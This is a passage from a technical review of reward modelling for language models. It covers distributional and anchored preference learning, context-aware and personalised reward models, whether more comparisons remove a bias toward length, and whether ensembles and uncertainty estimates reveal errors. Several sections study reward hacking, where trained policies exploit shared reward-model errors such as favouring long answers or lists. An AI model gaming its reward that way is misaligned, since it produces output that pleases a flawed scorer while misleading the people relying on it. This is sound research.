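Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of values instead of one score. In the simplest version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

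P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ).

The formula resembles the one for Gaussian processes, but the spread here represents variation in what people want, so it does not shrink as comparisons accumulate. A second version learns a probability for each of several fixed values, which allows distributions of any shape.

They tested both on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which judgement each label represented. For each jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response, the test paired a harmful response with a safe one. Each low estimate in the table is the first percentile of its distribution.

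| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, low estimate | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several fixed values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several fixed values, low estimate | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

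The distributions did reveal the hidden context. In the normal version, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in value with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with both. Learning a distribution reduced the problem with jailbreaks only when the developer also ranked responses by a low estimate. This pessimism about disagreement makes sense for harm, where one group's strong objection may deserve a near-veto, but is harder to justify for matters of taste.

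The method also fails to recover the average value in the 60–40 example. A wins more than half the comparisons, so the formula can fit the data only if μ_A is higher than μ_B, although B is worth more on average. A developer might see from the learned spread that people disagree, but the means would still wrongly rank A above B.

### Adding a second kind of label

Comparisons alone also do not determine the size of the spread. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A 60% win rate fits both a lead of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 and a lead of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10.

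Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale with two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Call the bars t1 and t2, and let q1 and q2 be the probabilities of clearing them. If z1 and z2 are the points at which Φ equals q1 and q2, then

s = (t2 − t1) / (z1 − z2) and μ = t1 + s × z1.

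With the bars at −1 and 1, suppose 69% of people say a response clears the low bar and 31% say it clears the high one. Then z1 is 0.5 and z2 is −0.5, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2. If the figures for another response are 98% and 2%, its mean is also 0 but its standard deviation is 0.5. Direct comparisons between the two would split evenly, but the anchors show that the first divides opinion and that nearly everyone finds the second middling.

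Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with anchors on one of these datasets, HelpSteer3, scored between 79.9% and 83.8% on RewardBench, depending on where the anchor labels came from. An ordinary model scored 79.4%, and one that learned a spread without anchors scored 78.7%. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, where the ordinary model scored 60.9% and the anchored models scored between 61.4% and 63.0%. When they used the reward models to train a policy with reinforcement learning, the policy's gold score kept rising or held steady with the anchored models but soon fell with the unanchored spread model.

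It is unclear how much of this comes from fixing the scale. Existing datasets have no anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues took them from a strong public reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 as a judge. The anchored models therefore learned from a capable model's labels, which the main baselines did not have. Each label is also one model's judgement of a response instead of the share of people who would accept it, so the learned spread may partly reflect how hard that judgement is to predict.

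### Following a preference stated in the prompt

If the 40 raters want short answers because they are on their phones, a developer could put that fact in the prompt. A single score would then be enough if the reward model took the fact into account. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) showed that the error in a margin is at most the error in judging responses once the context is known plus the error from guessing the context wrongly.

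To reduce the first part, they had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in matched pairs. The two examples in a pair share a prompt and two responses but have different criteria, and the better response under one criterion is the worse one under the other. For an essay on pineapple pizza, one criterion is whether it gives facts about nutrition and history, and the other is whether it covers the economic effects. A 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better response 51% of the time without the criterion and 87% with it. After training on such examples, it reached 98.5%.

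This training resembles training on ties. The same response wins once and loses once, so training does not reinforce a preference for length that is independent of the criterion. The model could still learn to prefer length through the criteria, for example if the longer response usually won when the criterion was rigour.

Reward models can also give their usual scores regardless of the criterion they are given. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate bad responses higher, which should have lowered agreement with people's original choices to far below 50%. On LMArena conversations, the original 7-billion-parameter model still agreed with those choices 65% of the time, and the retrained model 52%.

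*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a harder test with 1,097 sets of responses covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each set has four responses to one request, written by language models in styles that vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that makes that response the most suitable of the four, and two paraphrases of that prompt. In one set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response is matched with a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a prompt about a talk for teenagers.

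The evaluation covered 24 model configurations with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The last row of the table gives the scores a reward model would get if it ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt.

| Reward model | Correct on pairs | Best of four chosen | Same ranking for all paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
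| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Fixed order | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The best models clearly respond to the stated preference, but they choose the right response only about half the time. The 26 million curated comparisons behind Skywork-Reward-V2 did not remove the problem, and neither did using a much larger model. DPO-implied reward models came close to the fixed order. One scored 55.4% on pairs, compared with 62.7% for an explicit reward model from the same family.

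The errors are not all evidence of a default preference. A reward model with a fixed default would rank the responses identically for every paraphrase, and none of these models came close to doing so. Some errors probably occur because the models miss small differences in style, since accuracy was low on reasoning tasks, where Zhou and Li think the format leaves less room for style to vary. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, so the test may not represent how people state their preferences.

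### Fitting the score to a person

Users seldom state all their preferences, so other methods infer them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary RLHF averages over differences between people and serves some groups badly. Its reward model takes an extra input that represents the user and is inferred from that user's choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile of each user from that user's comparisons, much as in-context Bayesian reward models learn from examples in the prompt. Averaged over five invented users, accuracy rose from 53% without a profile to 64% with a profile based on two comparisons and 76% with one based on 32. The true profile gave 80%.

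Progress on real users is harder to judge. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,830 questions from different people, each with a rubric listing the points that person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and another that avoided it. On average, human checkers gave the first a rubric score of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The most accurate reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% accuracy in its best subject area.

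That figure does not measure personalisation, because the general reward models were given no information about the user. Any accuracy above 50% must come from differences that would matter to most readers, and the checkers did rate the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The more useful result is that adding a user's past questions directly to the prompt lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned those questions into a rubric, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. With a rubric, the reward model can check the response against stated criteria instead of having to infer from the history what matters.

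### Ratings against comparisons

Rating each response is the most obvious way to record how strongly people feel. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings with pairwise preferences on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on about 6,800 of these pairs.

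| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predict all five ratings | 92.4% |
| Predict the helpfulness rating | 93.0% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry loss weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness rating first, then the weighted Bradley–Terry loss | 93.7% |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well once the comparisons recorded how strong each preference was. The weighted loss counts a pair once for "slightly better", twice for "better" and three times for "much better". In the 60–40 example, this gives A 60 votes and B 120, so A's margin falls from 0.41 to −0.69 and B scores higher. The correction depends on "much better" meaning roughly the same to everyone.

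In the original worked example, though, a helpfulness rating would still not separate accuracy from length. If the longer, more accurate response gets a 4 and the other a 3, either feature can explain the difference. Separate ratings for correctness and verbosity could help, because the correctness rating shows which response is more accurate regardless of length. Training on all five ratings did slightly worse on RewardBench than training on helpfulness alone, but that benchmark is not designed to measure reliance on length.

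### The case for keeping comparisons

Defenders of comparisons can reply that rubrics and stated criteria require people to explain what makes an answer good, which Halpern and colleagues describe as much harder than recognising a good one. Comparisons are also cheap to collect at scale. LMArena's visitors supplied hundreds of thousands of single votes, whereas HelpSteer2 used three to five paid annotators per pair for its more detailed labels and ended up with about 7,100 usable pairs.

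Comparisons can also capture differences that ratings miss. Wang and colleagues' annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where they had given both the same helpfulness rating. Agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for the final comparisons and 0.79 for helpfulness ratings.

But agreement on comparisons was only 0.49 before Wang and colleagues filtered the data. For each pair, they kept the three most similar judgements, then dropped the pair if those three still differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Suppose five annotators split as in the 60–40 example, with three calling A slightly better and two calling B much better. The filter would keep the three who agree and record a slight preference for A. Some of the consistency comes from removing the disagreement that critics of the single score want to preserve.

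Defenders have a stronger argument when they say that richer labels bring their own biases. The person who writes a rubric decides which qualities matter, and guessing the context wrongly can produce a very confident preference for the wrong response. Labels from a language model may pass on that model's biases. Detailed explanations do not necessarily help either. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models to write out annotators' reasons before choosing, accuracy was at most 88.4%, compared with 90.0% for models of the same kind that learned only which response won. Ratings may also share the faults of comparisons. Annotators chose the second response they saw more often than the first (41.6% to 36.5%), and they also rated the second more helpful more often (39.3% to 33.9%). The second responses may have been better, but if the order influenced the annotators, using ratings did not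 prevent it.

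## Whether more data of the same kind removes the errors

Several of these remedies need new kinds of data, which would be unnecessary if enough ordinary comparisons removed the errors. Two results from 2026 reach different conclusions about this, but they are compatible because they make different assumptions about how annotators choose. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that with enough comparisons, Bradley–Terry training recovers the preferences in the data. Moya and colleagues prove that incidental features "generically" keep some weight even with unlimited data.

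### What unlimited data recovers

Pukdee and colleagues make no assumption about annotators. For each compared pair, let q be the share of comparisons that the first response wins, and let p be the share that the reward model predicts. They show that the average Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average, over compared pairs, of

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the KL divergence between the actual and predicted outcomes, and it is zero only when p equals q. If some reward function available to the model gives the right p for every compared pair, then unlimited data and perfect optimisation will recover all those probabilities. If none does, training finds the function with the lowest average divergence.

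One experiment on 16 items tested whether more data removes the errors when preferences contain cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A more often than any set of scores could explain. The cycles were designed to leave the best-fitting scores unchanged. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 without cycles and from 0.25 to 0.07 with them. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without cycles, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with them. With more data, the estimated scores came close to the best-fitting ones, but much of the error in the probabilities remained because no set of scores could reproduce the cycles.

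The guarantee covers only the pairs that annotators compare. In the worked example, even unlimited judgements of the original pair would not show how much of the preference is due to accuracy and how much to length. An appendix by Moya and colleagues contains a larger version of this problem. The simulated annotators give one relevant feature a weight of 0.1 and the incidental feature a weight of zero, but the two features always differ together. The comparisons therefore determine only the sum of the two weights, and training that starts with both at zero would give each 0.05. As expected with such pairs, the incidental weight did not shrink with more data.

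Training may also recover preferences that nobody wanted. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the winners and losers are drawn independently from two sources, the data always fit a Bradley–Terry model. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winners' source to its probability under the losers' source. Suppose a developer takes every chosen response from a strong language model that writes long answers 80% of the time, and every rejected one from a weak model that does so 20% of the time. If length is unrelated to accuracy within each source, a long answer scores log 16, or about 2.8, higher than an equally accurate short one. More data of this kind will make the estimate of that margin more precise but will not reduce the margin.

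### What "generically" leaves out

Moya and colleagues' theorem concerns a reward that is a weighted sum of relevant and incidental features. It assumes that:

- true quality gives incidental features no weight, and changing them alone would not change anyone's preference;
- margins are small enough to replace the logistic curve with a straight line;
- the pairs vary in every combination of features, so that the matrix S, the average of ΔΔᵀ, is invertible;
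- incidental features either differ on average between winners and losers or correlate with relevant ones.

They do not specify how annotators turn quality into choices. The theorem allows exceptions, but they have zero volume, so drawing μ (the winners' average lead in each feature) and S at random would produce one with probability zero.

However, annotators' choices link μ to S. Suppose that they follow a Bradley–Terry model with true weights v, which are zero for every incidental feature. Take the two responses in a random order and let D be the difference between their features, so that the true margin is m = vᵀD. The winner's features minus the loser's are D with probability σ(m) and −D otherwise. Averaging over pairs gives

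μ = average of (2σ(m) − 1)D ≈ average of (m/2)D = Sv/2.

Substituting this value of μ into the earlier solution for the learned weights, w = 2S⁻¹μ, gives w = v, so every incidental weight is zero.

This explains why length got no weight in the example in the section on ties, although winners led by 0.1 in length as well as 0.2 in accuracy. The average product of the two leads was 0.5. When annotators ignore length, its weight always cancels to zero in this way. If the average product rose to 0.8, winners' average lead in length would rise to 0.16 and the length weight would still be zero. A length lead above 0.16 would then mean that length helps to predict the choice even when the difference in accuracy is known.

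The result does not require small margins. When annotators choose this way and the reward model has the relevant features, the slope of the exact loss is zero at the true weights, and if S is invertible, no other weights achieve as low a loss. "Generically" therefore excludes the case where the standard assumption of reward modelling holds, as long as annotators respond only to features that the model can represent.

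### What the simulations tested

Moya and colleagues state that their proof excludes exact cancellation, but they do not mention that Bradley–Terry annotators produce it. They simulated such annotators in the run described earlier, which used 10,000 comparisons and 15,000 training steps and ended with incidental weights above the predicted level. They attribute the excess to margins too large for the straight-line approximation. But the exact solution is also zero here, so unfinished training and sampling error are better explanations. Their correction for large margins multiplies all the weights by the same number, so it would leave zero weights at zero.

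The approximation worked well in a simulation without annotators. Moya and colleagues drew the winner's features minus the loser's from a normal distribution with a freely chosen mean μ and covariance C. Such data still imply preferences. Comparing the probabilities of D and −D shows that the first response wins with probability

σ(2μᵀC⁻¹D).

This is a Bradley–Terry model with weights 2C⁻¹μ, which are usually nonzero on incidental features. The simulated data therefore look as if they came from annotators who care about those features, and the reward model recovers that preference, as Pukdee and colleagues' theorem predicts.

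Another simulation is harder to interpret. According to its listed settings, annotators used only the relevant features, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the incidental ones. Yet with up to 50,000 comparisons, accuracy under reversed correlations levelled off just below 50%. If the incidental features merely tracked the relevant ones, this accuracy should have approached the accuracy on familiar pairs. Perhaps the incidental features instead tracked the recorded choices, including the annotators' mistakes, and so carried information that the relevant features lacked.

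### What brings the weight back

The most likely cause in real reward models is that they represent the relevant features poorly. Suppose that accuracy and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that the reward model receives only a noisy measurement of accuracy, with an independent error also of variance 1. For small margins, the best weights are 0.43 on measured accuracy and 0.29 on length for every unit of weight that annotators put on true accuracy. With a correlation of 0.9, the weights are 0.16 and 0.76. Length gets this weight because it helps predict true accuracy, so the weight remains however many comparisons the developer collects. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem in their convergence proof by assuming that the true reward is a function of the features the model receives.

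A bias in the judges also persists, because more of their comparisons only teach the model the same bias more precisely.

Labels without noise can teach a reward model to favour length even when annotators judge only accuracy. Suppose that one response in every pair is one unit more accurate, and that it is also one unit longer in half the pairs and half a unit longer in the rest. Let w1 be the model's weight on accuracy and w2 its weight on length. Bradley–Terry annotators would choose the more accurate response equally often in both cases, so the margins w1 + w2 and w1 + w2/2 would have to be equal, which gives length no weight. If annotators never err, each training step adds a positive multiple of (1, 1) and of (1, 0.5) to the weights, so training from zero always leaves length with at least half as much weight as accuracy. More varied pairs can prevent this. For example, if the feature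 differences are jointly normal, the weights learned from unlimited data point in the right direction even without noise.

The straight-line approximation ignores the logistic function's curvature, which can make length seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose annotators put a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0 on length. In every pair, one response is one unit longer than the other. The longer response is also one unit more accurate in half of the pairs and four units more accurate in the rest. The approximate formula gives weights of 0.33 for accuracy and 0.59 for length, but minimising the exact loss gives the correct weights of 1 and 0.

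Stopping training early affects the learned weights. If accuracy and length have equal variances and a correlation of 0.99, training from zero learns the sum of their weights 199 times faster than the difference. Even if annotators care only about accuracy, the length weight first rises to 48% of the weight they put on accuracy. It then takes about 26 times as long to fall to half of that peak as it took to reach it. A developer who stops when the loss has nearly levelled off will probably stop while length still has substantial weight.

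### Why finite data can look hopeless

A high correlation also makes the estimates much noisier. For small margins, p(1 − p) is about 1/4, so the curvature matrix from the Laplace approximation, without a prior, is

H ≈ (n/4) [1, ρ; ρ, 1],

where n is the number of comparisons and ρ is the correlation between accuracy and length. Inverting it gives a variance for the length weight of

(4/n) × 1/(1 − ρ²).

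If the features have a correlation of 0.99, a developer needs about 50 times as many comparisons (1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50) to estimate the length weight as precisely as if they were uncorrelated.

The table is calculated for annotators who give accuracy a weight of 0.40 and length no weight. Once the correlation reverses, the reward model misranks most pairs if its length weight exceeds its accuracy weight. The last column gives the chance that sampling error alone causes this.

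| Comparisons | Standard deviation of length weight, no correlation | Standard deviation of length weight, correlation 0.99 | Chance of misranking most reversed pairs, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Under 0.1% |

A developer with 1,000 comparisons could easily conclude that the reward model had a lasting preference for length, when 50,000 would almost certainly have removed it. Without a prior, these errors are as likely to penalise length as to reward it. A standard normal prior on each weight makes the error more systematic, because it favours an even split when the data provide little information. With this prior, the average length weight is about 0.16 after 100 comparisons, 0.06 after 1,000 and 0.015 after 5,000.

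The same correlation gives a connectivity of 0.01 if accuracy and length vary independently in the test responses. This makes the error bound from Pukdee and colleagues 100 times looser than with uncorrelated training data. When the model cannot represent the true preferences, the bound also includes an error term that more data do not reduce, and part of this term grows as connectivity falls.

A guarantee for unlimited data can also say little about realistic amounts. Sun and colleagues bound the error in a neural reward model's predicted probabilities by a quantity that shrinks roughly as

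n^(−s/(s + d)),

where d is the number of input features and s combines two measures of how regular the true preferences are. With s = 4 and d = 512, halving the bound would take 2¹²⁹ times as many comparisons. This is a worst-case bound and real models may learn much faster, but the proof does not show that they do.

### An experiment with growing data

Moya and colleagues tested the effect of more data on a small neural network. Simulated annotators judged responses by a hidden quality score. The network's input was a scrambled mixture of ten noisy readings of quality, ten incidental features and one shortcut feature that tracked quality almost perfectly. In the test, the incidental features and the shortcut favoured the worse response.

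The network's accuracy on this test stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary comparisons rose from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy reached about 70%. The ties had little effect in small datasets, where sampling error was still large. In separate runs with 50,000 pairs, the network without ties was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the incidental features agreed with quality than when they opposed it. Ties reduced this gap to about 45 points, so the network still relied heavily on those features.

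The plateau is good evidence that more data of the same kind can fail to remove the errors, but not that it usually fails. Each relevant feature measured quality with an error of standard deviation 1, so averaging all ten would leave an error of about 0.32. The shortcut was about six times quality plus noise of 0.15, so it measured quality with an error of only 0.025. Within the training distribution, the best prediction therefore relies almost entirely on the shortcut, and a network that learned the data perfectly would fail the reversed test. The hotel experiment does not show that failure is usual either, because its labels contained no noise and its correlations were close to perfect.

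### What would settle the question

An easy first step would be to repeat the neural-network experiment with an exact measure of quality among the relevant features. If accuracy under reversed correlations then rose with the number of comparisons, poor measurement of quality would explain the plateau. The experiment would also need a weaker shortcut, because at the original strength, 128,000 comparisons would determine the shortcut's weight only about as well as 80 comparisons with uncorrelated features.

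Testing this on real reward models would require independent datasets of several sizes from the same source, perhaps from 10,000 comparisons to several million. Researchers would train several reward models at each size until the weights stopped changing, relaxing any prior or penalty as the data grew. They would then measure the average reward margin in favour of the longer of two responses that careful judges had found equally good. More data would be enough if this margin fell to zero, but not if the results from different datasets converged on a margin above zero.

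Researchers could look for the cause of a lasting length preference by repeating the test with labels from a gold model whose scores ignore length, once with Bradley–Terry noise and once without. They could also add a checked accuracy rating to the reward model's input. If the preference disappeared only with the rating, the reward model had been using length to infer accuracy. If it remained with human labels but disappeared with the gold model's noisy labels, the likely cause would be the annotators' own bias or choices that no single score can represent.

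The Skywork researchers found that 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement, so adding more real data does not always help. But their benchmarks measured overall accuracy, and the extra pairs may have contained many wrong labels, so the result does not show whether a reward model's preference for longer responses would persist after training on more good-quality comparisons.

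## Whether a reward model's uncertainty reveals its errors

If some errors remain however many comparisons a developer collects, it would help if the reward model were uncertain where it is wrong. Probabilistic updating and pessimism both depend on this. A developer can use the posterior to find errors only if it is wide where its average estimate is wrong. Pessimism discounts uncertain rewards, which protects the policy only if the discount falls on responses that the model overrates.

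### A hundred repetitions of one comparison

Suppose 100 annotators judge the pair from the worked example and all choose the longer, more accurate response. With the same prior, the best weights satisfy w = 100 × σ(−2w), so accuracy and length each get a weight of 1.96. The Laplace approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.78. The table compares this result with two earlier ones.

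| Judgements of the original pair | Length weight and its standard deviation | Estimate two standard deviations low |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.34 ± 0.92 | −1.50 |
| 100, split 73 to 27 | 0.49 ± 0.72 | −0.95 |
| 100, unanimous | 1.96 ± 0.78 | 0.40 |

After the unanimous judgements, even the low estimate rewards length. A policy trained on it would gain 0.40 for each extra unit of length, although the data contain no evidence that anyone likes long responses. The low estimate turns positive after about 40 unanimous judgements.

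This confidence comes from the prior. To fit the judgements, the model needs a margin of about 3.9, which it could produce with weights of 3.9 and 0 or with an even split. Both predict the annotators' choices equally well, but the prior penalises the square of each weight, which makes the even split 46 times as probable. After a single comparison, the margin was only 0.67, and the even split was just 1.12 times as probable. Repeating the comparison increased the margin, so a mild prior assumption about sharing credit led to a firm conclusion.

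Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives 2.03 ± 0.78, so even without the approximation, a correctly computed posterior can overgeneralise with confidence. The uncertainty grows for unusual responses, but this does not prevent the problem because the margin grows too. A response ten units longer than another has a margin of 19.6 ± 7.8, and both numbers grow in proportion to the extra length, so the low estimate keeps rising. A penalty on the variance does eventually stop the policy from favouring longer responses. With β = 1, the discounted margin turns negative at about 6.5 extra units, compared with 1.9 after the split judgements.

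Developers rarely collect 100 judgements of one pair, but thousands of different pairs in which the better response is also longer would have the same effect on this two-feature model.

### What calibration can detect

The usual check on a model's probabilities is calibration. Among all the pairs for which the model predicts a 70% chance that the first response wins, the first response should win about 70% of the time. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins and averages the discrepancies:

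expected calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|.

A reward model can have a low calibration error even if its uncertainty doesn't reveal which of its predictions are wrong. Suppose it predicts 70% for a group of pairs, half of which have a true probability of 50% and half 90%. The average true probability is 70%, so calibration is perfect, yet every prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

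Measured calibration also depends on which pairs are in the test set. After the 100 unanimous judgements, the model assigns 98% probability to the same choice on a similar pair, which is about right. But for two equally accurate responses one unit apart in length, its most probable weights wrongly predict that 88% of people would choose the longer one. If the test set has no such pairs, neither calibration nor held-out accuracy will reveal this error.

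A more direct test is to measure each prediction's error and check whether errors are larger where the model's uncertainty is higher. Researchers can calculate the rank correlation between error and uncertainty or, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, rank the test responses by uncertainty and measure the error on the least uncertain half. Both methods require some independent measure of the truth.

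### Early results with ensembles

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test of this kind on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on a large set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They used this oracle to label the data for ensembles of reward models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The members of each ensemble started from the same language model but had different random final layers and different samples of the data. For each test pair, they compared the members' disagreement with the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

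The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. In separate tests against human labels, the ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated, even though disagreement was a poor guide to its errors. Choosing 4,096 comparisons by disagreement also gave no better reward model than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. They tested only summarisation and noted that random selection might be unusually hard to beat there.

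Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested that suspicion by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points or less.

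The reward models disagreed much more about responses selected by optimisation. When one reward model selected responses through best-of-n sampling, models with a different pretraining seed gave the responses it selected much lower scores than it did. Models with the same pretraining seed as the selecting model also overrated those responses. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds usually chose different responses from the same set of 16.

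The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed won 87.3% of the time, and one that varied the pretraining seed won 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. A separate language model used as a judge also favoured the ensembles, but it detected more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

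These gains came mostly from combining models. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average worked slightly better than the plain average in some tests with smaller models, but the plain average was usually the best method or close to it.

Some errors persisted in every ensemble. In a helpfulness dataset, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses were lists, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to favour lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about half of the responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the chosen summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The ensemble members agreed that these changes were improvements, so disagreement between them did not reveal the errors.

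In the worked example, training without a prior raises both weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes. If ensemble members start from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 and train until the margin is 4, their length weights will be 2 ± 0.07. They agree only because their starting weights were nearly equal. Pretraining with another seed changes the features themselves, which can alter how a model divides credit between accuracy and length, much as changing the unit of length did in the first section. But if accuracy and length go together in every comparison, every member is still likely to give length some credit.

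### Errors that disagreement cannot show

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, turn this observation into a proof. Suppose that each of J reward models gives a response the score

quality + c + u,

where c is an error they all share and u is an independent error of each model's own. If V(c) and V(u) are the variances of these errors, then

variance of the average score's error = V(c) + V(u)/J

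expected disagreement = V(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Averaging more models reduces the effect of u, but c remains in full and does not appear in the disagreement at all.

No calculation on the scores alone can recover an error that all the reward models share. Suppose every model gives a long response 3 points. The response may deserve all 3, or it may deserve 1 and receive 2 extra for its length. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic computed from them is too. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence about quality or an assumption about the errors.

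Partly shared errors also limit the value of adding members. If the average correlation between the models' errors is ρ, then J models are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated that an ensemble of four existing reward models was worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for the accuracy of an ensemble. The figure of 1.5 may be too low, however, because another reward model stood in for true quality, and any noise in its scores would look like an error shared by all four.

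Even a small shared error can have a large effect on the policy when the KL penalty is weak. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that the damage can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. It also proves that a policy trained on an ensemble of reward models approaches the ideal policy as the ensemble grows, if the members' errors average out to zero. A bias that the members share would still affect the policy.

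### Four methods compared

The broadest recent comparison is *RewardUQ*, which tests four ways of attaching uncertainty to a reward model.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Largest starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks reading the same fixed features | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of low-rank weights that adjust the whole network | 4 billion |
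| DPO with dropout | 20 passes that each switch off random features before the output layer | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace posterior over the final layer | 32 billion |

The researchers started with general Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion. They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, trained it on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench.

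Each method gives a response an interval of plausible scores. The researchers call a prediction confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. Their ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

ranking score = T / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − F / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

Here, a is accuracy, T is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and F is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A model with 80% accuracy, T of 60% and F of 4% scores 0.71 − 0.11 = 0.60. If F rises to 12%, the score falls to 0.38, although accuracy is unchanged.

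The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that use fixed features did much better when they started from a Skywork model, which had already been trained on 26 million comparisons. When they started from a general language model, they did worse than the two methods that adjust the network itself. The researchers conclude that most earlier studies could have got better results by starting from a reward model.

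Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Larger models made more confident correct predictions, but their confident mistakes did not fall as quickly. Smaller models gave more predictions near 50%, but they too were slightly overconfident in their other predictions.

Calibration was reasonably good, with an expected calibration error usually below 0.10. The error on the predicted bounds, measured by how far the observed frequencies fell outside them, was typically below 0.04. One exception was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose bounds became much less reliable. But low errors on the bounds are weak evidence that the uncertainty is informative, because bounds of 0% and 100% would contain any observed frequency. The method also calculates a separate interval for each response and combines the extremes,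 so uncertainty that the two responses share widens the bounds instead of cancelling.

The researchers also used intervals of two standard deviations on each side for the ensembles of heads and for dropout, but only half a standard deviation on each side for the Bayesian head. Together, this narrower interval and their simplified Laplace formula would raise the low estimate of the length weight after 100 unanimous judgements from 0.40 to 1.6.

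*RewardUQ* deliberately trained no policies, to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the many other things that affect reinforcement learning. Its results therefore show which models can identify doubtful pairs on a benchmark, but not whether a policy can find responses that the models confidently overrate.

### The case for uncertainty estimates

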